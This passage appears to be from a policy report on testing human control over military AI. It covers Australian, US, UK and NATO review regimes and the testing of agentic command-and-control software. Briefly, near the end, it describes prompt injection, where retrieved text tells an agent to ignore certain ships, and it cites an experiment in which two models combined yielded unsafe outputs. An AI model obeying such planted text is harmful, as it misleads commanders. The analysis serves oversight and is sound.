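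Next, the team fills in a risk matrix, a table with a row for each activity. Its eight columns list the activity, the ethical issue, the risk, the actions to take, the timeline, the outcome, the person responsible and the status. In Devitt and colleagues' example, the issue is unjust bias in an algorithm and the risk is "High". The action is to evaluate and reduce the bias during the first two quarters, and the status is "50% complete".

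That row doesn't include how biased the algorithm was or how much bias would be acceptable. The 50 per cent refers to the work, so the bias might not have fallen at all. The risk column is also oddly narrow for an ethical tool, because it is for the risk "to the project objectives" if nobody addresses the issue. The example outcome is less risk to the project, such as more support from stakeholders. A team that followed the instructions literally could rate a danger to civilians as low if it was unlikely to delay the project.

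The third document is the Legal and Ethical Assurance Program Plan, which a contractor would write when the ethical risk is above "a certain threshold" that the report doesn't set. The draft template requires the contractor to describe the decisions that the software will make or support, how it works with operators, and how the contractor will prevent misuse and supervise subcontractors. The contractor also has to answer the questions for the five facets and set training requirements based on the legal and ethical analysis.

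This plan comes closest to requiring measurement. It must state the main objectives and methods of verification and validation, and identify the design milestones at which the contractor will test whether the equipment suits the performance, skills and training expected of its users. A buyer could insist on time margins and error rates in the plan, although the template doesn't name any measures. The template also refers to an "Australian Defence Framework for Ethical AI", with four Xs in place of a document number. A November 2021 draft of *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2022) states that Australia had not adopted an AI governance framework specifically for Defence.

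### One operator and 17 vehicles

Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) first formally applied the method in *Case Study*, to a system much like the four aircraft but larger. They started from Allied IMPACT, a research prototype that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States built to let one operator direct many uncrewed vehicles. In a 2018 exercise, one person managed 17 vehicles. Each normally needs a team of about four, so the operator was potentially doing the work of about 68 people.

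The operator directs the vehicles by calling a "play", a term from American football. If she chooses "search an area", for example, the software suggests a vehicle and a plan. One module checks plans against policies such as airspace rules, and another takes her through nine steps before she can release a weapon. The study describes a hypothetical future version fit for deployment, which would also estimate her mental workload from her voice and eye movements. If she were overloaded, it could hold back less urgent information or take over some of her tasks.

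One person did the study full-time between November 2020 and February 2021. She read the documents, interviewed experts, watched a demonstration and went through the 20 topics in turn. She also classified the problems that operators had reported during the exercise.

The report on the exercise noted that the prototype gave operators no way to acknowledge a message. Anyone reading the logs afterwards would struggle to tell whether an operator had seen a message or had been too busy to respond. Gaetjens and colleagues conclude that it would be unreasonable to hold the operator accountable for acting or failing to act on such a message. The log of vetoes in the four-aircraft example has the same gap.

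The modules could also contradict each other. In the exercise, the module that authorises attacks failed to update during a weapons engagement. The briefing module described an engagement that the authorising module did not appear to have approved. Developers had assembled the prototype quickly from parts built in four countries, so these faults are weak evidence of how a finished product would behave. But Gaetjens and colleagues point out that a deployable version would be more complex, and that nobody could test every interaction between its parts.

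Other risks would remain even if everything worked as designed. The software might hide information from an overloaded operator that turns out to be vital to her decision. The plays can also restrict her. Someone without the software might improvise, but she has to choose from a fixed list and may not have time to design a new play. Under the NATO group's dimensions of control, the hidden information would reduce her understanding of the situation and the fixed list would reduce her freedom of choice, and she may not notice either effect.

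Gaetjens and colleagues ask how many vehicles one person can reasonably manage and be accountable for, but don't try to answer the question. The fan-out calculation described earlier gives a rough answer. If each of 17 vehicles needs 20 seconds of attention at a time, each must be able to operate safely on its own for 320 seconds while the operator deals with the other 16. If all 17 propose strikes at once and each proposal takes 56 seconds to check, the last one waits almost 15 minutes. Seventeen vehicles may therefore be reasonable for routine patrols but far too many for attacks.

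The study also produced seven scenarios for exploring the risks further, but testing them was outside its scope. In one, a cyber-attack deprives the operator of the software's routes, plays and vehicle assignments. This scenario would make a good trial, because testers could switch off the software in a simulator and count how many of the vehicles the operator can still control.

### The gaps it named, and its verdict on the method

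Gaetjens and colleagues recommended that Defence develop policy in three areas, of which accountability was the most important for human control. They wanted Defence to decide which decisions a machine may make by itself, who is responsible for those decisions, and how much a person must know about a recommendation before she can fairly be held accountable for authorising it. They also asked whether operators would be senior enough for their new responsibilities, since one person might be responsible for decisions that dozens used to share.

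The second area was training. Operators and commanders would need to understand how the software reaches its recommendations and when to distrust them, and developers would need to know when colleagues would have to answer for the software's decisions. The third was data, for which they recommended common rules on collection, processing, storage and use. They had not had time to examine Defence's existing policies thoroughly, and acknowledged that some relevant ones might already exist.

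They judged the method comprehensive, effective and flexible, but suggested many improvements. Because 20 topics are too many for most projects to study in depth, they proposed rating each from 1 to 3 for the system being assessed and concentrating on the 3s. They asked for a glossary, clearer links between the topics and the three documents, and a guidebook with examples for each document. They noted that "accountability" in the method mostly means keeping records, and wanted it to cover who answers for the outcome. They thought the law facet was too narrow because it covers little beyond protected symbols, surrender and de-escalation.

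The favourable verdict deserves some caution. Kate Devitt was the method's lead author, a co-author of the case study and one of the experts interviewed for it. She and Jason Scholz, who also co-wrote the method, helped to write a later case study by Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A method for ethical AI in Defence*. An independent team might have found the method harder to use. Gaetjens and colleagues also used only an adapted version of the checklist. They didn't fill in the risk matrix or write an assurance plan, so their study provides no evidence that either works.

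### The 2026 policy settings

The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), published in March 2026, applies to almost all of Defence's AI, from research to decommissioning. It requires AI to be lawful, follow a set of ethical principles and have controls in proportion to its risks. It covers office software as well as weapons, but not the Australian Signals Directorate, the electronic intelligence agency, which has its own framework. The policy's stated purpose includes implementing the international commitments Australia made in 2023 and 2024.

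Every AI-enabled system must have an Accountable Officer, the official who answers for it at the current stage of its life cycle. This might be the person in charge of design while the system is being developed, then a capability manager once it is in service. The officer can delegate work and authority but remains accountable. Other officials are accountable for their own contributions, and nobody can transfer accountability to the technology.

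Accountable Officers must document the transfer of a system from one to the next. Before the transfer, the outgoing officer must record and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls, and communicate them to the successor. If trials showed that an operator could safely supervise only two of the four aircraft, for example, the official who bought the system would have to pass on that limit, and the official who received the system couldn't later claim not to know about it if crews were supervising four.

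The Accountable Officer must also make sure the system has an appropriate "control model". This describes how the user and the technology interact, how people exercise control throughout the system's operation, and how the system interacts with other machines. Examples include a human in or on the loop, human-machine teaming and teaming between machines. These labels don't establish how much control anyone has, but the officer must explain the model's limitations when handing over the system. For the four aircraft, the officer could record that the operator's veto depends on a working data link.

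Controls must be proportionate to the likely and possible consequences of using the system. They include training, procedures, "robust Test and Evaluation", reviews after incidents, and reporting. A tool that summarises meetings would need far fewer controls than software that proposes targets.

The policy fills part of the accountability gap that the case study identified by specifying who is accountable for a system at each stage. Naming a senior official also makes it harder to put all the blame on the operator. But the policy doesn't specify how much an operator must know, or be able to change, before she can fairly be held accountable for her part. It requires users' training to match the risk, but doesn't specify what they should be able to do afterwards. For data, it contains principles about bias and traceability but no detailed rules, although it lists Defence's separate data strategy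 as a related document.

### The missing tests

The policy does not say how Defence will test any of this. It lists "Robust Test and Evaluation" among its controls but gives no method, measure or threshold. It also does not require operators to take part in the tests, or anyone independent of the project to check the results.

A short policy that covers everything from logistics software to submarines can't prescribe one test, and Defence may put the details in other documents. In 2019 it told a UN meeting how it controls autonomous weapons, including by testing them. *Meaningful human command* (2023) summarises this stage as including software verification, reliability evaluation, identification of limitations, Article 36 reviews and personnel training. But a project could do all of these without measuring whether its operators were in control.

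In a sentence or two, the policy could require each Accountable Officer to choose measures and pass marks before testing begins, and to record the results with the other documents at each transfer. It would not have to prescribe a test. At present, an officer could comply by writing that operators may be overloaded, listing extra training as the control and accepting the risk. The next officer would know that overload was a risk, but not whether it affected one decision in 100 or one in three.

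Recent public criticism has focused on other problems. The Strategist's *The ADF is integrating AI faster than it can govern it* (2026), published three months after the policy, contrasts about A$425 billion of planned military investment with rules that are still being written. It recommends points at which AI-assisted decisions must wait for human review, records that let auditors examine important decisions, and a public statement of what Australia won't delegate to AI. It doesn't discuss the policy or testing, and it wrongly describes Article 36, which concerns legal reviews of new weapons, as a requirement for human judgement in targeting.

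A mandatory pause for review would help if it gave people more time, which the operator of four aircraft lacks. But if the reviewer has only the same screen and another 40 seconds, the pause adds a second person with nominal control. Defence would have to test the review points too, by planting mistaken recommendations and counting how many the reviewers stop.

### What a risk register records

The Australian risk matrix is a type of risk register, a list of risks that names someone responsible for each. A project could use the matrix to meet the policy's requirement to document risks and controls. Whether the matrix measures human control depends on what the team writes in it. The two examples below show different ways to record the invented trial described earlier, in which operators made an informed choice in time for 15 of 30 mistaken proposals.

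| Column | An entry that fits the method | An entry that measures control |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Console design | Simulator trial of the strike alert |
| Ethical issue | The operator may lack time to check proposals | The operator may be unable to make an informed choice before weapon release |
| Risk | High | A mistaken strike on civilians |
| Actions | Add an alarm and run a trial | Present 30 mistaken and 30 sound proposals in random order |
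| Timeline | First two quarters | Before the decision to field the system |
| Outcome | The operator notices proposals sooner | Informed and timely choices in 15 of 30 cases; at least 19 in 20 required |
| Person responsible | Human factors lead | Human factors lead runs the trial; Accountable Officer decides what follows |
| Status | 100% complete | Requirement not met |

Both versions are accurate. An official who reads the middle column sees a serious risk that someone has dealt with. If she reads the right-hand column, she sees that operators failed half the time, and she has to delay the system, change it or accept responsibility for the risk. The method permits either version, and its own example resembles the middle column. A register filled in like that example shows that people discussed human control and gave someone a task, but it doesn't show whether anyone has control.

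Even so, the discussion can be valuable. Devitt and colleagues wanted to ensure that teams consider ethical risks, assign people to them and answer for how they handle them, which is a more modest aim than measurement. The 2018 exercise revealed that operators couldn't acknowledge messages. One person then used documents, interviews and a list of topics to explain why this mattered for accountability, which a count of operators' errors would not have shown.

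A register is therefore useful for deciding what to test, provided the results are recorded in it. An auditor could check this quickly by looking for entries where worse results would have stopped the project. If there are none, the project team could have completed the register without finding out whether operators can stop a mistaken strike.

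## Legal review, policy approval and test authority

Before armed forces field a weapon, lawyers decide whether it is lawful, senior officials decide whether policy allows it, and testers report whether it works with the people who will use it. Passing one of these reviews does not settle the other two. A rifle that jams on every tenth shot is lawful, but no army should issue it. A government can also forbid its forces to use a lawful weapon.

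An American dispute in early 2026 shows how easily people treat these decisions as one. In January the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring suppliers to let it deploy their AI models for "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The AI company Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, partly because it thought the technology was not yet reliable enough, NDTV reported. Testers establish reliability, so showing that a use is lawful doesn't answer that objection. The Pentagon could fairly reply that its own testers should judge reliability, rather than a supplier, but it would then need test procedures for that kind of model.

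### Who decides, and on what evidence

In the United States, the three decisions work roughly as follows.

| | Legal review | Policy approval | Operational testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Would international law prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances? | Does the department want its forces to have the weapon, and within what limits? | Does it work in realistic conditions with typical users? |
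| Who answers | Lawyers of the service buying the weapon, with the Pentagon's General Counsel for autonomous weapons | Three senior officials | Each service's test agency runs the trials; the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the most important ones |
| Main evidence | The design, its intended use, its expected effects and test data | The legal review, the test plans or results, training and doctrine | Trials with representative crews and equipment |
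| Stage | Before development and before fielding, and again after significant changes | Before formal development and before fielding | Mostly late in development, and again after fielding |

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The treaty leaves the procedure to each state, and no international body checks the result. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons under its own policy since the 1970s. In Britain, military lawyers at the Ministry of Defence's doctrine centre conduct these reviews.

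The reviewer checks whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a specific military target or limit its effects as the law requires. The review covers the weapon's normal or expected use. Commanders remain responsible for the lawfulness of each attack.

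It is less clear whether decision-support software needs a review. If officials treat a program that proposes targets as an office tool, weapons lawyers may never see it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues that the kill chain, the linked steps from finding a target to attacking it, should itself count as a weapon system. The objection is that maps and radios also contribute to attacks, and lawyers can't review everything. A workable test might be whether errors in the software's output could lead a crew to attack something it otherwise wouldn't. That test would require a review for a program that proposes targets but not for one that orders spare parts.

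### What a lawyer needs from test data

A lawyer reviewing an ordinary bomb can learn a great deal from its design, such as the weight of explosive and how far it tends to land from the aiming point. A learned model's behaviour comes from its training data, and engineers can't tell from its design how it will classify an unfamiliar vehicle. The lawyer therefore depends on testers and needs more from them than an overall accuracy score.

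Suppose the software in the four-aircraft example proposes strikes on 95 per cent of the military vehicles it sees and, by mistake, on 2 per cent of the civilian ones. In a stretch of desert with 100 of each, it makes 97 proposals, 2 of them mistaken. With the same error rates on the edge of a town with 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones, it makes about 39 proposals, half of them mistaken. A lawyer could reasonably approve the software for the desert and refuse it for the town, but only if she knows both error rates and has an estimate of how many military and civilian vehicles are in each place.

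She also needs the results for each kind of place, weather and object, with the number of trials for each. If the software misidentifies 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, most of those might be ambulances, which the law specially protects. She needs to know what the software does with objects unlike anything in its training data, and what happens after it makes a mistake. The law sets no acceptable error rate, so she has to judge whether the weapon can distinguish well enough for its intended use, given the precautions available to its users.

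Review by an operator is often one of those precautions. A lawyer might write that the weapon is lawful because a trained person will review each strike. In the invented trial described earlier, operators made an informed choice in time for only 15 of 30 mistaken proposals. A lawyer who never sees that result won't know that her opinion relies on a safeguard that worked only half the time. If a legal opinion depends on human review, the file should contain evidence that operators can carry it out.

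The test data also have to be independent. The Department of Defense's manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (DoDM 5000.101, 2024) requires testers to keep one set of data that the developers never see. This set must share no items with the developers' data and must include situations unlike the training data. A lawyer should want results on this set because developers can't have adjusted the model to fit it.

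### When a change calls for a new review

Article 36 applies to new weapons, and 2006 Red Cross guidance extends it to existing weapons modified in ways that alter their function. This is harder to apply to software than to a larger warhead, partly because the same training data can produce different models on different runs, according to the Pentagon's manual. A legal opinion therefore has to identify the software version it covers.

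A sensible rule is that a change calls for a new legal review if it could alter a fact on which the last opinion relied. This works only if the opinion lists those facts. Suppose the lawyers approved the four-aircraft system for daylight strikes on military vehicles over open country, on the understanding that an operator could stop a mistaken strike. Officials might then treat later changes like this:

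| Change | New legal review? | New policy approval? | New tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster data link | No | No | A short check of the stop command |
| Retrained vehicle classifier | If the pattern of errors has changed | If the approval named the old version | Yes, before the lawyers decide |
| Use over towns | Yes | If the approval covered only open country | Yes |
| Eight aircraft for each operator | Yes, because the opinion relied on her | If the approval specified four | Yes, with crews |

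Testers have to examine the retrained classifier first, because nobody can tell from the code whether its pattern of errors has changed.

A memorandum signed by U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in September 2026 could reverse that sequence for some equipment. It is meant to speed up the approval of weapons against drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Lawyers should finish their reviews within 10 days of receiving the required information. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk, and they must use another service's existing test results. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected copy in November, so the final terms may differ.

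These rules prevent several services from examining the same gun barrel, but with learned software, somebody has to decide whether an update creates new risk before anyone has reviewed it. The ten-day deadline allows enough time to read good test data but not to collect them. Its effect will depend on whether "required information" includes error rates by location and object type, and results from trials with operators.

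### Directive 3000.09 and its senior review

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, governs the policy decision in the United States. The directive first appeared in 2012, and its 2023 revision added ethical principles, a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to advise on reviews, but no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons, according to Breaking Defense (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

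An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree to development. For fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

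Besides setting the general standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators. Training and doctrine must let operators and their commanders understand the system's capabilities and limits in realistic conditions. The weapon must complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with the commanders' and operators' intentions, or if it can't, stop or request further input. Testers could measure compliance with each requirement, but the directive doesn't specify how many operators must understand the interface, or how quickly.

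Several kinds of weapon don't need the senior review. They include semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and operator-supervised defences that protect crewed ships or occupied bases from incoming missiles.

This last exemption gives a project manager a way to avoid senior review in the four-aircraft example. If the operator has only a veto, the system is a supervised autonomous weapon, and three senior officials have to approve it. If the designers require her approval for every strike and remove the veto-only mode, the system becomes semi-autonomous and the officials no longer have to approve it. The change makes a lost link less dangerous but gives her no more time to check each proposal. Nobody at the senior level will then ask whether her approvals mean anything, although legal review and testing still apply.

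The directive doesn't cover decision-support software that isn't part of a weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the categories rather than replacing them. An update could extend the senior review to any system that proposes targets faster than its crew can check them.

### What American testers must find out about operators

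In operational testing, typical users try a system in realistic conditions. This usually follows developmental testing, in which engineers look for faults while they can still change the design. DAU (2026), the Pentagon's acquisition university, has a separate guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems. American law bars a major programme from moving beyond low-rate production until it has completed initial operational testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the equipment is effective. A bad report embarrasses the officials buying a weapon, but they can still buy it because the director has no veto.

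DoDM 5000.101, in force since December 2024, sets out what this testing must cover for AI-enabled systems. It is more specific about operators than the other American texts. It requires every test strategy to include a plan for evaluating the human-machine team, using methods that include quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators. Its main list of what testers should evaluate covers some of the NATO group's six parts of control better than others.

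| Part of control | What the manual's list includes |
|---|---|
| Freedom of choice | Nothing specific |
| Ability to affect behaviour | Whether users can react to unexpected behaviour and prevent unintended outcomes |
| Time | How quickly the system responds to the user, but not how long the user needs |
| Understanding of the situation | Nothing specific |
| Understanding of the system | Whether users can interpret its actions and decisions |
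| Ability to predict behaviour | Whether users can predict its actions, including when it leaves its expected performance range |

The list is open-ended, so careful testers can add what it omits, but others can comply with it and still miss a great deal. "Workload", for example, means how much work the system can handle, so a project could report it without measuring how hard the operator was working. Testers must also evaluate whether there is confidence between user and system. An operator who completely trusts faulty software would do well on that item unless testers compared her confidence with the software's performance record.

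The Department of Defense manual contains no pass marks. Each programme's test team helps choose performance measures for the AI and must define what would make the test adequate, such as how closely the test data match the conditions of use. Two projects could therefore give operators the same prediction test, with one setting the pass mark at 60 per cent and the other at 90 per cent.

A larger gap is that the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning until test procedures for them mature. It concentrates on models trained on labelled examples, such as the vehicle classifier. In June 2026 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, announced "an interoperable network of AI agents" for battle management and targeting, according to NDTV. If those agents use language models, the manual doesn't cover them. General rules on operational testing still apply, but they contain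 no procedures specific to such software. This gap also weakens the Pentagon's reply to Anthropic, because the Pentagon was asking to judge the reliability of models that its own AI test manual leaves out.

### What changed in Washington in 2026

Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) makes the most serious claim about the January AI memorandum, that it "apparently removed" the requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement. Later evidence weighs against this. The Congressional Research Service still listed the 2023 directive as current policy in March, and a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV in June described the requirement as in force. The president also ordered the Pentagon that month to update the directive, which would have been odd if the memorandum had already set aside the directive's main standard.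 The concern behind the claim is more reasonable, because the Arms Control Association also read the memorandum as implying that the Pentagon would reassess earlier restraints.

The Joint Chiefs' revised targeting doctrine doesn't approve any weapon or exempt one from the senior review. But according to NDTV, it says the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" that it doesn't supply. The document is unclassified but unpublished, so outsiders can't check how its warnings relate to its predictions.

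The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, orders an update to the directive within 90 days, a deadline that fell on 3 September, and a review every year after that. The update has to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum doesn't use the phrase "human judgment". Its closest term is "controllability", defined as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This is weaker than the NATO group's definition of control because it doesn't require the person to be informed or to act in time, so grounding an aircraft after a mistaken strike counts as corrective action.

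According to Tan, the update was still pending on 24 July. No revised directive appears to have become public since the deadline passed. If none has, the 2023 text remains the best guide to American policy, though anyone relying on it should check for a replacement.

The memorandum also set a 3 October deadline for standard methods to test, evaluate, verify and validate national security AI. The Pentagon is to prepare its share through the National Security Agency. White House officials will review the methods before any publication, and they may never be made public. The White House linked the methods to the maintenance of high-security systems but did not mention operators.

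In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to cut its staff from 94 to 46 and end its contractor support, arguing that the office duplicated work done elsewhere. The services' own test agencies still run the trials, but the office's staff judge whether those trials are good enough. They also wrote the manual and would have to extend it to generative AI.

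A different office, which manages education on the Pentagon's responsible AI guidelines, had filled only 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026. The figure comes from a Government Accountability Office report described in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office, which is Congress's auditor, surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 AI projects. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the guidelines are in a memo and don't have the force of a department instruction.

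Congress may also change who does the testing. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that Hegseth wants a path to a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. A Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority, though the provision is only in that committee's version of the bill. The services already test the equipment they buy, so the change wouldn't be entirely new. The risk is that a command whose purpose is to field autonomous weapons would also judge whether they are ready. Much would depend on whether the director's smaller office kept the power to reject the command's test plans.

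### Britain and NATO

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. It applies to AI throughout defence, so it covers a program that proposes targets even if the program isn't classed as a weapon. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks throughout a system's life. The most serious risks go to the ministry's leaders for approval.

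JSP 936 puts into practice five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022. The responsibility principle requires projects to have "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised". Another requires that the relevant people appropriately understand a system and its outputs. These two are closer to human control than "human-centricity", which is about assessing a system's good and bad effects on people. But, as with the Australian checklist, a project could fully define the means of control without showing that they work.

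Britain also has no exact counterpart to the Pentagon's test director. Project teams gather the evidence, often as a safety case, and regulators inside the ministry oversee safety. Each project therefore sets its own threshold for human control when it chooses what to claim.

NATO allies adopted six principles in October 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes appropriate human-machine interaction and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Reliability includes testing within well-defined uses. The members buy most of the alliance's weapons and decide how to apply the principles to those weapons.

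In 2022 NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board, whose first task was to develop a certification standard for responsible AI. The standard was meant to help companies and institutions check that their projects comply with international law and NATO's values. Such a certificate could help buyers compare suppliers' paperwork. The standard would also have to specify the crew, the task and the conditions in order to certify human control.

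NATO has shown that allies can agree on technical certification. Its STANAG 4671 sets airworthiness requirements for large uncrewed aircraft, so that one country can accept another's evidence that an aircraft is safe to fly. Like the accreditation of uncrewed vessels in Australia, the standard doesn't cover the operator's control over weapons. NATO's research group has written requirements for human control with blanks for the values. These would be a natural starting point for a similar agreement, since allies would only have to agree on how to measure and report the values, not on the values themselves.

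### How close each regime comes to a threshold

| Text | Nearest thing to a test of human control | Who would have to supply the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Whether the weapon can be used lawfully, sometimes on the assumption that an operator reviews its targets | The state's own lawyers, case by case |
| Directive 3000.09 | An interface that trained operators readily understand | The project, subject to senior review |
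| DoDM 5000.101 | Whether users can predict, interpret and react to the system's behaviour | The project and its testers |
| JSP 936 | Defined means of control and appropriate understanding | The project, subject to approval according to risk |
| NATO principles | Appropriate interaction and the ability to deactivate | Each member |

None of these contains a measurable threshold, and neither does Australia's 2026 policy. The American manual comes closest, because it names abilities that a tester can observe and requires a plan for observing them, but it is narrower than the British directive, JSP 936, which covers every kind of AI. For example, the American manual and its tests would not apply to a language model that proposes targets. JSP 936 would cover such a model in Britain, but would not require any particular test of its operators.

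### Flexible standards

Flexible wording has several advantages over a fixed score. No single level of human judgement suits every weapon, and published figures could help an enemy. A fixed score also encourages projects to train crews just to pass the test, and testers have too little experience with newer kinds of AI to know which scores matter.

Delay can also cause deaths. One principle in Hegseth's counter-drone memorandum is that commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov. Suppose that a new gun would save two soldiers a month and that trials with crews take three months. Waiting for the trials would then lead to six deaths. Suppose also that, if the gun is fielded at once, there is a probability *q* that crews will misread the display and shoot down a friendly helicopter with 12 people aboard before anyone corrects the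 fault. Fielding it at once would then lead to an expected 12*q* deaths, so waiting is better only if *q* is more than one half.

This argument is strong when *q* is small, but the trials are the commander's best source for *q*. The Patriot crews of 2003 had a system with known classification problems that nobody had told them about. The memorandum's interim approvals are better than either waiting for the trials or skipping them. A unit could use the gun immediately, well away from friendly air routes, while other crews test it, which would keep most of the benefit and remove most of the danger. This requires flexible timing, but the gun can still fail the tests.

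The main problem with a purely flexible standard is that practice can change a great deal while the wording stays the same. If an operator supervises one aircraft this year, four next year and 17 the year after, officials could describe each arrangement as an appropriate level of human judgement, and no single step would look like a change of policy. With a recorded threshold, such as informed and timely choices in 19 of 20 cases, each step either meets the threshold or requires someone to lower it and sign the decision.

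Flexible standards also leave the judgement to people who have reasons to be lenient. The project team wants to finish, the commander wants the equipment, and the officials above them have promised to move faster. Even acting in good faith, they can come to accept whatever the current design provides as "appropriate". An independent test office can resist this, but it needs enough staff to read the results and a standard to judge them by.

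The United States could set that standard in its existing senior review, which takes place once before formal development and again before fielding. At the first review, when nobody has test results to defend, the three officials could approve a figure for each part of control, chosen for that weapon and classified if necessary. At the second, they could compare those figures with what crews had achieved in operational tests. They could still accept a weapon that fell short, for instance in an emergency, but they would have to record the decision and their reasons. The Pentagon could add this requirement to the directive in a paragraph, and extend it to semi-autonomous weapons and targeting software so that adding an approval button would not exempt a system.

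## Systems that change after they are tested

A system that meets every threshold when it enters service may no longer meet them all a year later. Test results apply to one version of the equipment, used by certain crews in certain conditions, and all of these change. Engineers retrain the software, experienced operators leave and their replacements have never seen the system go wrong, and the enemy puts up decoys or moves into towns.

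Armed forces have traditionally dealt with systems that change after testing by controlling the changes. They record the exact configuration they tested, and when someone proposes a change, they decide which tests to repeat. This works much less well for AI agents, which can change without anyone altering them. An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal through many steps it chooses for itself. It may search databases, operate other software, keep notes from one day to the next and delegate parts of the job to other agents. A headquarters might use agents to keep a map of enemy ships up to date or to suggest where to send each unit.

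### Eight assumptions behind established tests

Ulysse Richard, Heather Frase and four colleagues examined how agents affect established testing in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, published in August 2026. They screened 26 documents, mainly from the US, UK and NATO, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the document specified what testers examine, at what stage and against what criterion. They then identified what each method assumes about the system under test. About a dozen interviews with people from military testing, procurement, AI evaluation and policy helped them interpret the results.

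They found eight assumptions and used fictional command-and-control scenarios to show how agents weaken each one. Five of them are in the table.

| What testers assume | Scenario | How the agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and sample each class | Software proposes moving two units: a maintenance unit, and the unit screening the main attack an hour before it starts | Both count as "unit reassignments", so testers may sample the harmless one and never see the other |
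| They know what the inputs will be | Software that maintains a naval picture decides which ships and aircraft to ask for data | It may consult different sources in each test, so testers can't tell what caused a result |
| The system's connections are fixed before deployment | An ally's software joins a coalition network, bringing its own rules of engagement | The certified list of connections is immediately out of date |
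| The objective stays the same | Software reorders priorities across several headquarters | A sensible response to new intelligence looks the same as a misreading of the commander's intent |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Three agents separately plan supplies, strikes and reconnaissance | Each plan is sound, but they assume different positions and timings |

An enemy could also exploit the second assumption, because language models can mistake text they retrieve for instructions. Checking an incoming report's format wouldn't catch a sentence telling the agent to ignore ships from a certain port.

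For the last assumption in the table, Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which an attacker got unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two AI models. Each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked separately. The experiment shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe together, but it doesn't show how often this would happen in a headquarters, because the attacker chose the combination deliberately.

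The remaining three assumptions are that repeated trials sample a stable process, that evidence stays valid until someone declares a change, and that an operator can supervise the system.

The study is better evidence of what official documents assume than of how badly agents perform, because the researchers inferred the difficulties from how agents work and did not test any agents. They acknowledge that classified programmes and informal practice may already address some of these difficulties. They also recruited their interviewees through personal contacts.

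### Whether repeated trials measure the same thing

The rule that 59 successes in a row support a success rate of 95 per cent applies only if every trial is an independent sample of the same process. Language models make this assumption less reliable because they can give different answers to the same question, even with settings that should prevent it. Agents make it less reliable still because each step affects the next. If an agent gets each of 50 steps right 99 per cent of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it completes the task correctly in about 60 per cent of runs.

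In the study's scenario, two staffs give the same problem to the same planning software and receive different options, though neither staff has made an error. Officers can still judge each plan on its merits. To judge the software, testers have to run the same problem many times and measure how much the plans and the time taken to produce them vary.

An average success rate is not enough, because agents with the same average can fail in different ways. Suppose an agent scores 90 per cent on ten planning problems. It may always solve nine of them and always fail the tenth, so the commander can avoid using it for that kind of problem. Or it may fail each problem one time in ten, so that no problem is safe to give it. One run of each problem could easily produce the same score in both cases, but ten runs of each would almost certainly distinguish them.

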